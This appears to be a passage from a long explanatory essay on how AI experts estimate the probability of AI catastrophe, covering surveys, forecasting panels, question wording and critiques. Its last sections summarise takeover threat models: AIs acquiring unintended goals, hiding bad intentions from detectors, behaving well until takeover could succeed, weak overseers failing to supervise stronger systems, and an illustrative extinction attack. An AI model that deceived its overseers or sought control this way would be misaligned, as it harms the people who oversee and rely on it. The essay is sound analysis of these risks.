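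Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Of the 111 people who responded, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Their answers formed two loose clusters:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** People in this cluster tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They wanted AGI sooner.
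- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** People in this cluster tended to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They favored more caution.

The clusters overlap a good deal. Before reading any of the study's materials, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, as someone would who thinks the true risk is 2% and that the public has heard 50%.

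Respondents who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.) Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

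Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, though people who already find the arguments persuasive are also likelier to learn the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so either one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Reading a short article about AI risk also did little to change anyone's mind.

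Respondents chose among never building AGI, building it "eventually, but not soon", building it soon, and developing more powerful systems as fast as possible. The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided, and apparently 36% of them preferred rapid development. Neither academics nor the sample as a whole came close to a consensus.

The safety researchers' answer is relevant because a person certain that AGI would kill everyone whenever it came should choose "never". But the survey included only about eight safety researchers, if the percentages for occupation are right. Their average scores on the belief statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered that part. Most came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded the study. If 10% of all safety researchers were near-certain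 of doom, a random sample of seven would have about a 48% chance of including none of them. These seven were not a random sample, so the survey provides almost no evidence about how common near-certainty is.

### Forecasting panels

Subject experts are not necessarily good forecasters, so some organizers have also recruited superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

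Individual estimates of the chance of extinction by AI this century ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Fewer than one participant in 20 therefore put the chance at 40% or higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth wave of questions, from May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

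| The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who held these median views and thought those two possibilities were equally likely and the only ones would have an overall figure of 6% for 2100. Under rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe this size from any cause at 15%, and typically attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. They can therefore regard AI as the leading threat this century and still expect no such catastrophe to happen.

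### Why the mean is higher than the median

The mean is higher than the median in every survey above that published both, because most answers are low and a few very high ones pull up the mean.

Suppose ten researchers estimate the risk at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.8%, close to the AI Impacts results. Removing the 80% estimate lowers the mean to 8.7% but leaves the median at 5%. A journalist could truthfully report that the average estimate is about 16%, or that six of the ten researchers put the risk at 5% or less.

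The mean and the spread of the answers together limit how many people can be near-certain. For the AI Impacts question about future AI advances, the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. At most about 9% of respondents could have answered 90% or above, however the others answered, because a larger share would have made the standard deviation higher. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 8% for the 100-year question and 12% for the one about control. The real shares are probably much lower.

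### How the wording of a question moves the answer

The AI Impacts results are inconsistent. The median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, but 5% for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, even though the second category includes the first and so must be at least as likely. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question, but randomly chosen groups of several hundred should not differ this much if people have stable estimates. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

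The format in which people answer can greatly change their estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) recounts a 2023 study in which the institute asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When people answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues mention a similar gap for AI risk in the same research, but note that the participants were college graduates and that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from part of the effect.

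Both formats influence the answers. A blank box with a percent sign encourages round numbers like 1, 5 and 10, and somebody who means "unlikely" may write 5%. A list of freak accidents suggests that the right answer is tiny. Experts can use small percentages, as the 0.08% from the 2026 panel shows. But the experiment is a good reason not to make much of the difference between medians of 5% and 1%, at least among people who have not thought hard about the question.

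Multiple-choice answers can have a similar effect. At about the time of Bensinger's survey, other researchers asked 75 people who work on AI safety and governance how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe was. Their question covered more scenarios than Bensinger's because it included deliberate misuse, yet the median estimate was only 10% and the mean 23%. Bensinger pointed out that the question offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have made low estimates look normal. But MIRI staff were about 2% of the respondents who gave an affiliation, compared with about 19% in Bensinger's survey, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from the answer format.

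Some alarming percentages are for events much smaller than human extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, respondents judged five kinds of risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes even if society takes pragmatic precautions. Those outcomes could include $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, which is about one person in 8,000 worldwide.

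### Who chooses to answer

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them:

| Survey | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | about 117 | 44 | 38% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those they invited.

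A low response rate adds little bias if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but a self-selected group can be very different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains only part of the gap, because the audience answered more than two years after the researchers and its question had an added condition about "unimpeded" development.

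Worried researchers might be overrepresented in the AI Impacts survey for the same reason. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this affected the median much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the extinction questions. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about those effects, and so are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction, gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

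### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

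He is right that this assumption matters. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of extinction if they do, their overall estimate is 1%, and a headline that reports 5% would overstate it.

However, the three questions in the first table above don't include that assumption. They refer to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and a respondent who considers the whole idea absurd can answer 0%. Their medians were 5% and 10%, no lower than the 5% for the question that did include the assumption, so the assumption is unlikely to explain why the numbers are as high as they are. Merely mentioning extinction, which any survey on the subject has to do, could still have raised them.

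Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. The criticism is fair, but more specific questions might not have produced lower estimates, since the version that named a cause had the highest median.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". This objection is harder to answer, because the evidence that AI Impacts uses to rule out bias partly supports it. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, activists are probably not driving the result, but many of the answers must be guesses made on the spot. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable. It defends them mainly as a correction to the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, and rough guesses are good enough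 for that purpose.

None of this helps the stereotype. If the questions exaggerate researchers' concern, then researchers are even further from near-certainty than their answers suggest.

### Do researchers privately expect worse?

Bensinger has argued that public estimates are biased in the opposite direction, making researchers sound more optimistic than they are. He wrote in 2021 that a scientist who calls a danger unlikely but worth preparing for sounds sober, while one who calls it likely sounds like "a doomsday-prophet crackpot". Pessimists may also keep quiet to avoid starting a panic or encouraging companies to race.

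There is some evidence that people understate their AI forecasts to others. One person who discussed the survey with Bensinger admitted giving lower probabilities of imminent advanced AI to listeners who might find high ones off-putting, and noticed this only after two such conversations. They also remembered feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier survey, on questions where reputable colleagues would probably say 10%. Bensinger's survey also produced higher numbers than most public estimates of the time. One commenter counted it as about the fourth highest of roughly 15.

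But if people hide their real estimates in public, other anonymous surveys should also have produced high numbers, and the same commenter noted that three earlier ones had not. The unusually high results may have had more to do with who answered, or with Bensinger's name on the survey. Bensinger acknowledged that respondents might have known his views and been influenced by them.

In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance to roughly the outcome in his question about inadequate safety research. In the survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He published the miss and thought it partly reflected changes in the field since 2017. Bensinger, a well-connected insider, believed that his colleagues were more worried than they let on, but he seems to have overestimated how worried they were.

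Some people probably still understate their estimates, particularly those who speak for companies or advise governments, but the understatement would have to be extreme for the stereotype to be true. A probability of 25%, the median at the 2026 summit, is odds of 1 to 3 in favor of catastrophe, while 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which is 27 times as high. The summit's organizers published the estimates without names, so respondents had little reputational reason to understate them. The attendees who did not agree to share their answers may have been more pessimistic, but even if all of them were nearly certain of catastrophe, there would have to be at least about 40 of them to raise the median to 90%.

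## How the answer changes with the question

A person's p(doom) depends on four choices: which outcome counts as doom, by what date, under what assumptions, and whether the person has allowed for other people's opinions. Changing any of these can change the number a great deal, even if the person's beliefs about AI stay the same. Most published figures omit at least one of the four, so listeners have to guess what was meant.

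### Which outcome counts

Two people can agree about the future without noticing, because they mean different things by "doom". A reader of Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) illustrated this with an invented conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning the chance that humanity loses control of its future. Bob puts that chance at 95%, but he says his p(doom) is 5% because he apparently counts only killing as doom. Alice takes him for an optimist, although he thinks loss of control is slightly more likely than she does.

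Some writers avoid the problem by defining their terms. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) specifies that he means only extinction by AI. This definition allows a simple calculation. Extinction would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, so if mathematicians could cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The same calculation would not work if "doom" also included futures in which most people survive.

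Christiano's estimates from April 2023 show how much the definition matters. He ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, at the time, and he published separate figures for several versions of the question. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labor obsolete. The components are as listed in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*:

| Outcome | Components | Total |
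|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those AIs go on to build | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 46% |

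The three totals overlap, because a takeover that kills most people counts toward all of them. To get 46%, Christiano took the whole 22% for takeovers and added only the deaths that happen without one. The same 46% can be split by who survives:

- 20 points are futures in which most people die within ten years.
- 11 points are takeovers that most people survive for at least that long.
- 15 points are other kinds of permanent damage.

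Christiano gave a 46% chance of an irreversibly damaged future, but most people are still alive after a decade in 26 of those 46 percentage points, or 57%. Even the other 20 points, in which most humans die, are not quite an estimate of extinction, since he explained in the comments that "most humans" meant more than half.

### How "50% doom" became a headline

Shortly before he published the breakdown, Christiano said on the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover with most humans dead. He also said there was something closer to a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. The second figure seems to be the 46%, rounded.

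Hoffman used the lower figure in the podcast's own newsletter, *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, telling subscribers that there was a 10–20% chance of misaligned AI leading to catastrophe. Two news outlets covered the interview on 3 May. Bove's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) has the lower figure in the headline and quotes both in the text. Cuthbertson's article for the Independent, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (2023), uses the higher one.

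Cuthbertson's headline left out the condition that AI first reaches human level, although the article included it. The article also described Christiano's worry as "the destruction of humanity", a poor description of a category in which most people usually survive the first decade. It didn't mention the 10–20%. Christiano's full breakdown had been online for six days when the article appeared. He said he had written it largely because people were misinterpreting numbers he had given on a podcast.

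Christiano also warned readers not to take the breakdown too literally. He wrote that they should treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. One significant figure is enough to tell 20% from 30%, while half of one is perhaps only enough to tell 10% from 30%. The 46% has a second digit only because its components add up to that number. He regarded just one of the figures, the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, as closely related to his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

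### By when

A longer time span can only raise an estimate. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us, while other people mean the chance that it does so in the next five or ten years.

Hubinger gives over 10% for AI killing everyone "within the next decade", whether or not anyone builds superintelligence in that time. Irving gives about 50% if someone does build it, with no deadline. Two people who agreed about everything could give these two answers, even though Irving's sounds far more pessimistic. If superintelligence had a 25% chance of arriving and doing its damage within the decade, and a 50% chance of killing everyone once it was built, the ten-year risk would be 12.5%. But Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so his ten-year estimate is probably not far below 50%, and they probably do disagree.

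Writers sometimes change the date by accident. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post correctly but then describes it as a "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". Hubinger's estimate covers the decade ending in 2036. If the risk were 10% and spread evenly over those ten years, the risk by 2030 would be only about 4%.

Hinton's 10–20% estimate has been reported for different outcomes. In December 2024, the Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. TechSpot quotes him giving the same range for the chance that "these things will take over", without saying by when. AI could take over without killing anyone, so someone who thought both outcomes equally likely would have to think that nearly every takeover ends in extinction. More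 likely, Hinton has a rough level of worry and gives the same range for whichever outcome he is discussing.

### Assuming what

An unconditional estimate is a person's overall probability, taking into account what they expect people to do. A conditional estimate assumes that something happens first, such as companies building superintelligence or governments failing to respond.

Christiano's 2023 figures took into account that people would try to prevent a disaster. When a commenter asked about a world in which nobody tried, he raised his estimate for takeover by systems that humans build from 15% to about 50%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. Someone who quoted only that last figure could make Christiano seem nearly certain of doom, when his overall estimate for any AI takeover was 22%.

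In this example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben both think there is a 95% chance of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence and the world does not respond effectively. Both are sure that companies will build it. They disagree only about how likely an effective response is. Ana puts the chance at 80%, and Ben puts it at 10%. For simplicity, an effective response removes the risk entirely in this example.

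- Ana's overall estimate is 20% × 95% = 19%.
- Ben's overall estimate is 90% × 95% = 85.5%.

Ana and Ben agree completely about how dangerous the technology is. Their estimates differ by a factor of 4.5 because they expect different responses from governments and companies. If either says "without an effective response, we are almost certainly doomed", a listener who forgets the first four words will think the speaker is sure of doom, though neither of them, even Ben, is near-certain overall.

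Two people can also disagree about the risk yet give the same p(doom). Suppose Carla thinks the risk without an effective response is only 20%, but sees just a 5% chance of such a response. Her overall estimate is 95% × 20% = 19%, the same as Ana's. Ana thinks a response would cut the risk from 95% to zero, and Carla thinks the cut would be from 20% to zero, so Ana should be willing to pay much more for one.

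Yudkowsky and Soares, whose main claim is itself conditional, object to single p(doom) figures for a similar reason. According to a note on the If Anyone Builds It site, there is "a world of difference" between people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe and people who think it can but won't. If most pessimists are in the second group but everyone assumes they're in the first, their estimates could discourage efforts that would prevent the catastrophe. The note recommends giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society.

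Estimating the risk with no response is difficult because "no response" is hard to define. Christiano called this "a pretty serious ambiguity" in his own conditional figures, since it is hard to separate policy from voluntary precautions. For an asteroid, the risk without human intervention is the chance that it hits. But companies work on making AI systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious point where ordinary product development ends and prevention begins.

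The economists Growiec and Prettner divided the overall risk into four component probabilities in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They knew of no expert estimates for any of the four, so they used illustrative scenarios matched to people's estimates of the overall risk.

### Whose opinions are included

In June 2024 Hinton said in a question-and-answer session that his own estimate of the existential risk was above 50%. He usually didn't give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. He arrived at 10–20% by taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

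Both of Hinton's figures are honest, but they answer different questions. The first is his independent impression, the probability his own reasoning leads to. The second, 10–20%, is his all-things-considered estimate, which treats the views of other informed people as evidence that his reasoning may be wrong. The second kind is usually the better guide for decisions. Someone who wants to know what Hinton adds to the debate needs the first, because a survey that averaged his 10–20% with the sceptics' answers would count the sceptics twice, once directly and once through him.

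Writers can make Hinton look more or less worried by quoting only one of his figures. The If Anyone Builds It site gives only "more than 50%", in a list meant to show how seriously experts take the danger. Most news reports give only 10–20%. Neither figure implies near-certainty, though "more than 50%" has no stated upper limit.

One LessWrong writer could not tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without assuming a mysterious breakthrough, and described this as a p(doom) of 100% "in that sense". The writer said the figure dropped a lot after allowing for their own ignorance. Some people who sound certain may therefore be reporting where an argument leads, before asking how far to trust it.

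### The case against using the numbers

Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, responded to Hubinger's post by asking why anyone with too many considerations to weigh wouldn't "just make up a number". Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of aviation data, but there is no record of AI-caused extinctions. She thinks averaging experts' guesses doesn't help, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one. She also thinks the numbers distract people from present harms such as deepfake scams.

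The most detailed criticism comes from two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI extinction, forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither reveals much about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
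- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, which nobody has observed hitting Earth, because they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts and calculate the damage. No comparable model exists for AI.
- **Personal judgment.** Without past cases or a theory, they argue, estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

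Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for the lack of an explanation when forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does too, except for events with a probability below 1%, which the second forecaster reports as 1% even if they are one in a million. The second forecaster greatly overstates the probability of rare disasters, but these errors affect the total score so little that reliably showing which forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

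That argument is strongest against estimates around 1%. It does much less to explain how someone's near-certainty could be mistaken without anyone noticing. If a forecaster regularly gave 95% to events that happen a fifth of the time, about five such forecasts would usually be enough to reveal the overconfidence. The lack of comparable cases is a more general objection, because it applies to estimates of 0.01%, 20% and 95% alike.

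Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these estimates in public policy, not to academic forecasting. They argue that governments should be able to explain why they restrict people's freedom, and that a number without a justification isn't an explanation. They think forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's effects on jobs, could be useful to governments.

King's objection is mainly about persuasion. He is worried about AI and thinks it legitimate to put probabilities on unique events, but most people find such probabilities strange. When someone attaches a strange number to a strange claim, listeners tend to reject both. He also thinks p(doom) has become a way to signal membership in a group, which encourages outsiders to see "doomers" as a single group and dismiss them all when one makes a bad argument. He would rather tell a general audience "It's risky", and give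 people who understand probability a precise description of the event.

### Replies from people who use them

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had many good parts but complained that it was one-sided, because it discusses why estimates might be too high and not why they might be too low. He said it also seemed to treat "the risk is unknowable" as though it meant "the risk is very low". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and Byrnes asked why those policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Finally, he complained that they dismissed the possibility of settling anything by arguing about AI itself.

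They had anticipated the first point in a footnote. They wrote that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions bear the burden of proof, and that reasons for underestimation were outside the essay's scope. This is a defensible rule for deciding when governments may restrict something, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. Evidence too thin to support an estimate of 20% is also too thin to support one of 0.01%.

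In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), host Liron Shapira accused Narayanan and Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which don't need a set of past cases behind them. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks probabilities for unique events are meaningless, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say they don't object to such probabilities in principle, only to these ones in practice.

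Shapira has since offered a more modest defense of asking the question. He puts his own figure at 50%, as in the title *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, but agrees that arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time if everyone were between 10% and 90%. He asks because many people are outside that range. By his account, more than a third of his guests either dispute the meaning of the question or give a figure like 0.1%. When Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball on the show, Tegmark gave a figure of over 90% and Ball gave one under 0.1%. Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

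Narayanan and Kapoor also use numbers in a similar way. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, and remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label. Their limit for techno-optimism is therefore around 0.015%. Nobody could defend that figure to two digits, but it conveys their attitude much better than the word "optimist", which Khan had also used.

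### If the numbers are only attitudes

The critics are probably right that nobody can distinguish a true risk of 15% from one of 25%. This weakens any argument that depends on small differences, including one that relies on the exact number of people above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 90% to 80%, for example, would add Andrew Critch, David Duvenaud and Hendrycks to the four near-certain people on the volunteer-edited list, making seven of 39, or 18%. It is fair to say that between a tenth and a fifth of the people on the list are close to certain of doom.

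The other estimates are imprecise, but they still don't express certainty. Christiano's example of how his answer might vary from day to day ranged from 33% to 66%, which is very wide but well short of 90%. For the stereotype to be true, people who say "20%" would commonly have to mean "almost certainly", but the people who do think doom is almost certain give higher numbers.

Dismissing every p(doom) as invented wouldn't support the stereotype either. Someone who does that can't use Yudkowsky's 95% as evidence that even Yudkowsky is certain, let alone everyone else. They would have to rely on what people say in words, and Hubinger said AI "could" kill all humans. If King is right that some people give a high p(doom) partly to show which group they belong to, a few of those who say 90% may be less sure than they sound.

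## What the near-certain researchers argue, and how others reply

Yudkowsky and Soares have made the most detailed case for near-certainty. Its main texts are MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (a list of difficulties that Yudkowsky first published in June 2022), his 2023 TIME article, and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument about superintelligence has four steps: developers can't choose an AI's goals, most goals conflict with human survival, a superintelligence would win any conflict, and nobody would get a second try. It doesn't require an AI to be conscious or hate anyone.

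### Training and goals

Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likens this to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA. Training rewards good behavior, but many different goals can lead to the same behavior. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or about smooth arm movements, bright colors or its owner's approval. Nobody could tell which from watching it paint, and the difference might not matter until the AI had more options.

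Their main evidence is human evolution. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but now that people can make Oreos and Doritos, it leads them to eat those. Similarly, natural selection favored whoever left the most descendants, yet many people use contraception.

The book applies this to Mink, a fictional chatbot trained to keep users chatting. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, describes several versions of what a superintelligent Mink might do. In the simplest, it cages people and makes them express constant delight at the conversation. In another, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to those instead. In a third, strings of nonsense text satisfy it more than any conversation.

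*AGI Ruin* also gives a reason to expect an AI's abilities to improve faster than its goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a wrong goal produces no error to correct if the system behaves well throughout training. Yudkowsky therefore expects competence to carry over to new situations better than good behavior does.

### Why most goals would be fatal

An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have reasons to get rid of people, because they might switch it off or build a rival, and because they use matter and energy that it could use to make paperclips. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that an AI could always pursue a little further. The main exceptions are goals that give real weight to human welfare, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such goals. In one ending of the book's scenario,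 the AI doesn't attack people, but its factories give off so much waste heat that the oceans boil.

Yudkowsky thinks humanity would lose any conflict with a superintelligence. In TIME, he compares such a conflict to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program, and to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. *AGI Ruin* describes one possible attack, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-copying machines that spread through the air, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once.

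In a slower scenario in the book, an AI called Sable releases a virus that causes cancer, and humanity then gives Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this only as an illustration. Showing that this plan would fail doesn't refute them, because they think a superintelligence would find another, just as a beginner can be confident of losing to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play.

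### Why there would be no second try

Yudkowsky says that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed at alignment on the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he argues that nobody would survive this kind of failure to learn from it. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

Developers can experiment on weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in stronger ones. An AI has little reason to attempt a takeover before it could succeed, and one that understands its situation can behave well until then. Training an AI against a detector of bad intentions teaches it partly to have better intentions and partly to hide bad ones. Yudkowsky also argues that a careful developer can't simply wait, because he expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy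 the world, five others will be too.

His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful AI that did some enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to meet even that standard.

### Getting above 90%

If the estimate were the product of the probabilities of the four steps, a person would need to give each step about 97.4% on average to reach 90%. Someone who gave each step 90% would reach only 66%. A person can therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on every step, quite confidently, and still not be near-certain of doom.

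Yudkowsky thinks survival requires many things to go right. Suppose there are 20 separate alignment problems, each with an 85% chance of being solved in time, and failing at any one is fatal. The chance of solving all of them is only about 4%, so a person could be optimistic about each problem and still be near-certain of doom. But this assumes the problems are independent. If one discovery would solve nearly all of them, the chance of survival could be close to 85%. Yudkowsky's remarks suggest that the problems overlap somewhat, since he thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing simple, reliable ideas, would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

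He also heavily discounts promising plans. He wrote in April 2022 that if a plan in a complicated, untested field seems 40% likely to work, its real chance is 0%, and that even a plan he himself thought sure to work, not just one that someone less careful did, might have about a 50% chance. Anyone who applies this rule to every safety proposal will be nearly certain of doom, almost regardless of what the proposals are. The rule probably contributes as much to his estimate as any of the four steps.

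### Yampolskiy, Leahy and Tegmark

Yampolskiy, who gives the highest estimates in the near-certain group, thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, however long people work on it, and has compared it to a perpetual motion machine. His claim is stronger than that of Yudkowsky, who says that none of the difficulties he describes is impossible to overcome in principle.

Yampolskiy's 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* bases this on the limits of what people can know about a system more intelligent than they are. People could not predict its decisions in detail, since anyone who could would be just as intelligent. They also could not fully understand an accurate explanation of its reasoning, or prove that a system which keeps learning and changing will never do anything catastrophic. Control would have to last forever, through every later version,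 and a single failure might end it.

That argument shows why small risks add up, but it doesn't by itself lead to his estimate of 99.9% within a century. A constant risk would have to be about 6.7% a year to reach that total. At 1% a year, the total after 100 years would be about 63%, and it could be much lower if safety methods improved and the annual risk kept falling. Although no one can check every conceivable program, people may still be able to design a particular program that they can check. The lack of a safety guarantee is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't establish that disaster will happen.

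Leahy, a co-founder of the company Conjecture, largely shares Yudkowsky's technical pessimism but puts more emphasis on the AI companies. He argues that they are racing to build something nobody knows how to control, and that alignment would take far more work than anyone is putting into it.

Tegmark gave his figure of over 90% alongside a 2025 paper he co-wrote at MIT on whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. The researchers studied four games, including one in which the overseer has to find a hidden flaw in computer code. When the stronger system had a 400-point Elo advantage, enough to score about 91% in chess, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in the most favorable game and less than 15% in the other three. These results support his pessimism, but the games are much simpler than supervising a real superintelligence, and going from these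 results to over 90% requires judgment. His figure also assumes a race to AGI, so it doesn't cover what would happen without one.

### Are they certain of doom?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that nobody will build it. They propose a treaty to halt AI progress, with inspections of large collections of AI chips and a limit, perhaps fewer than ten, on how many an unlicensed person may own. They expect the halt to last for decades and weakly suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment. This plan would be pointless if they thought extinction was inevitable. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives MIRI's objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development "before it is too late".

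Supporting a halt doesn't require near-certainty either. The If Anyone Builds It site says even a 5% chance of AI killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

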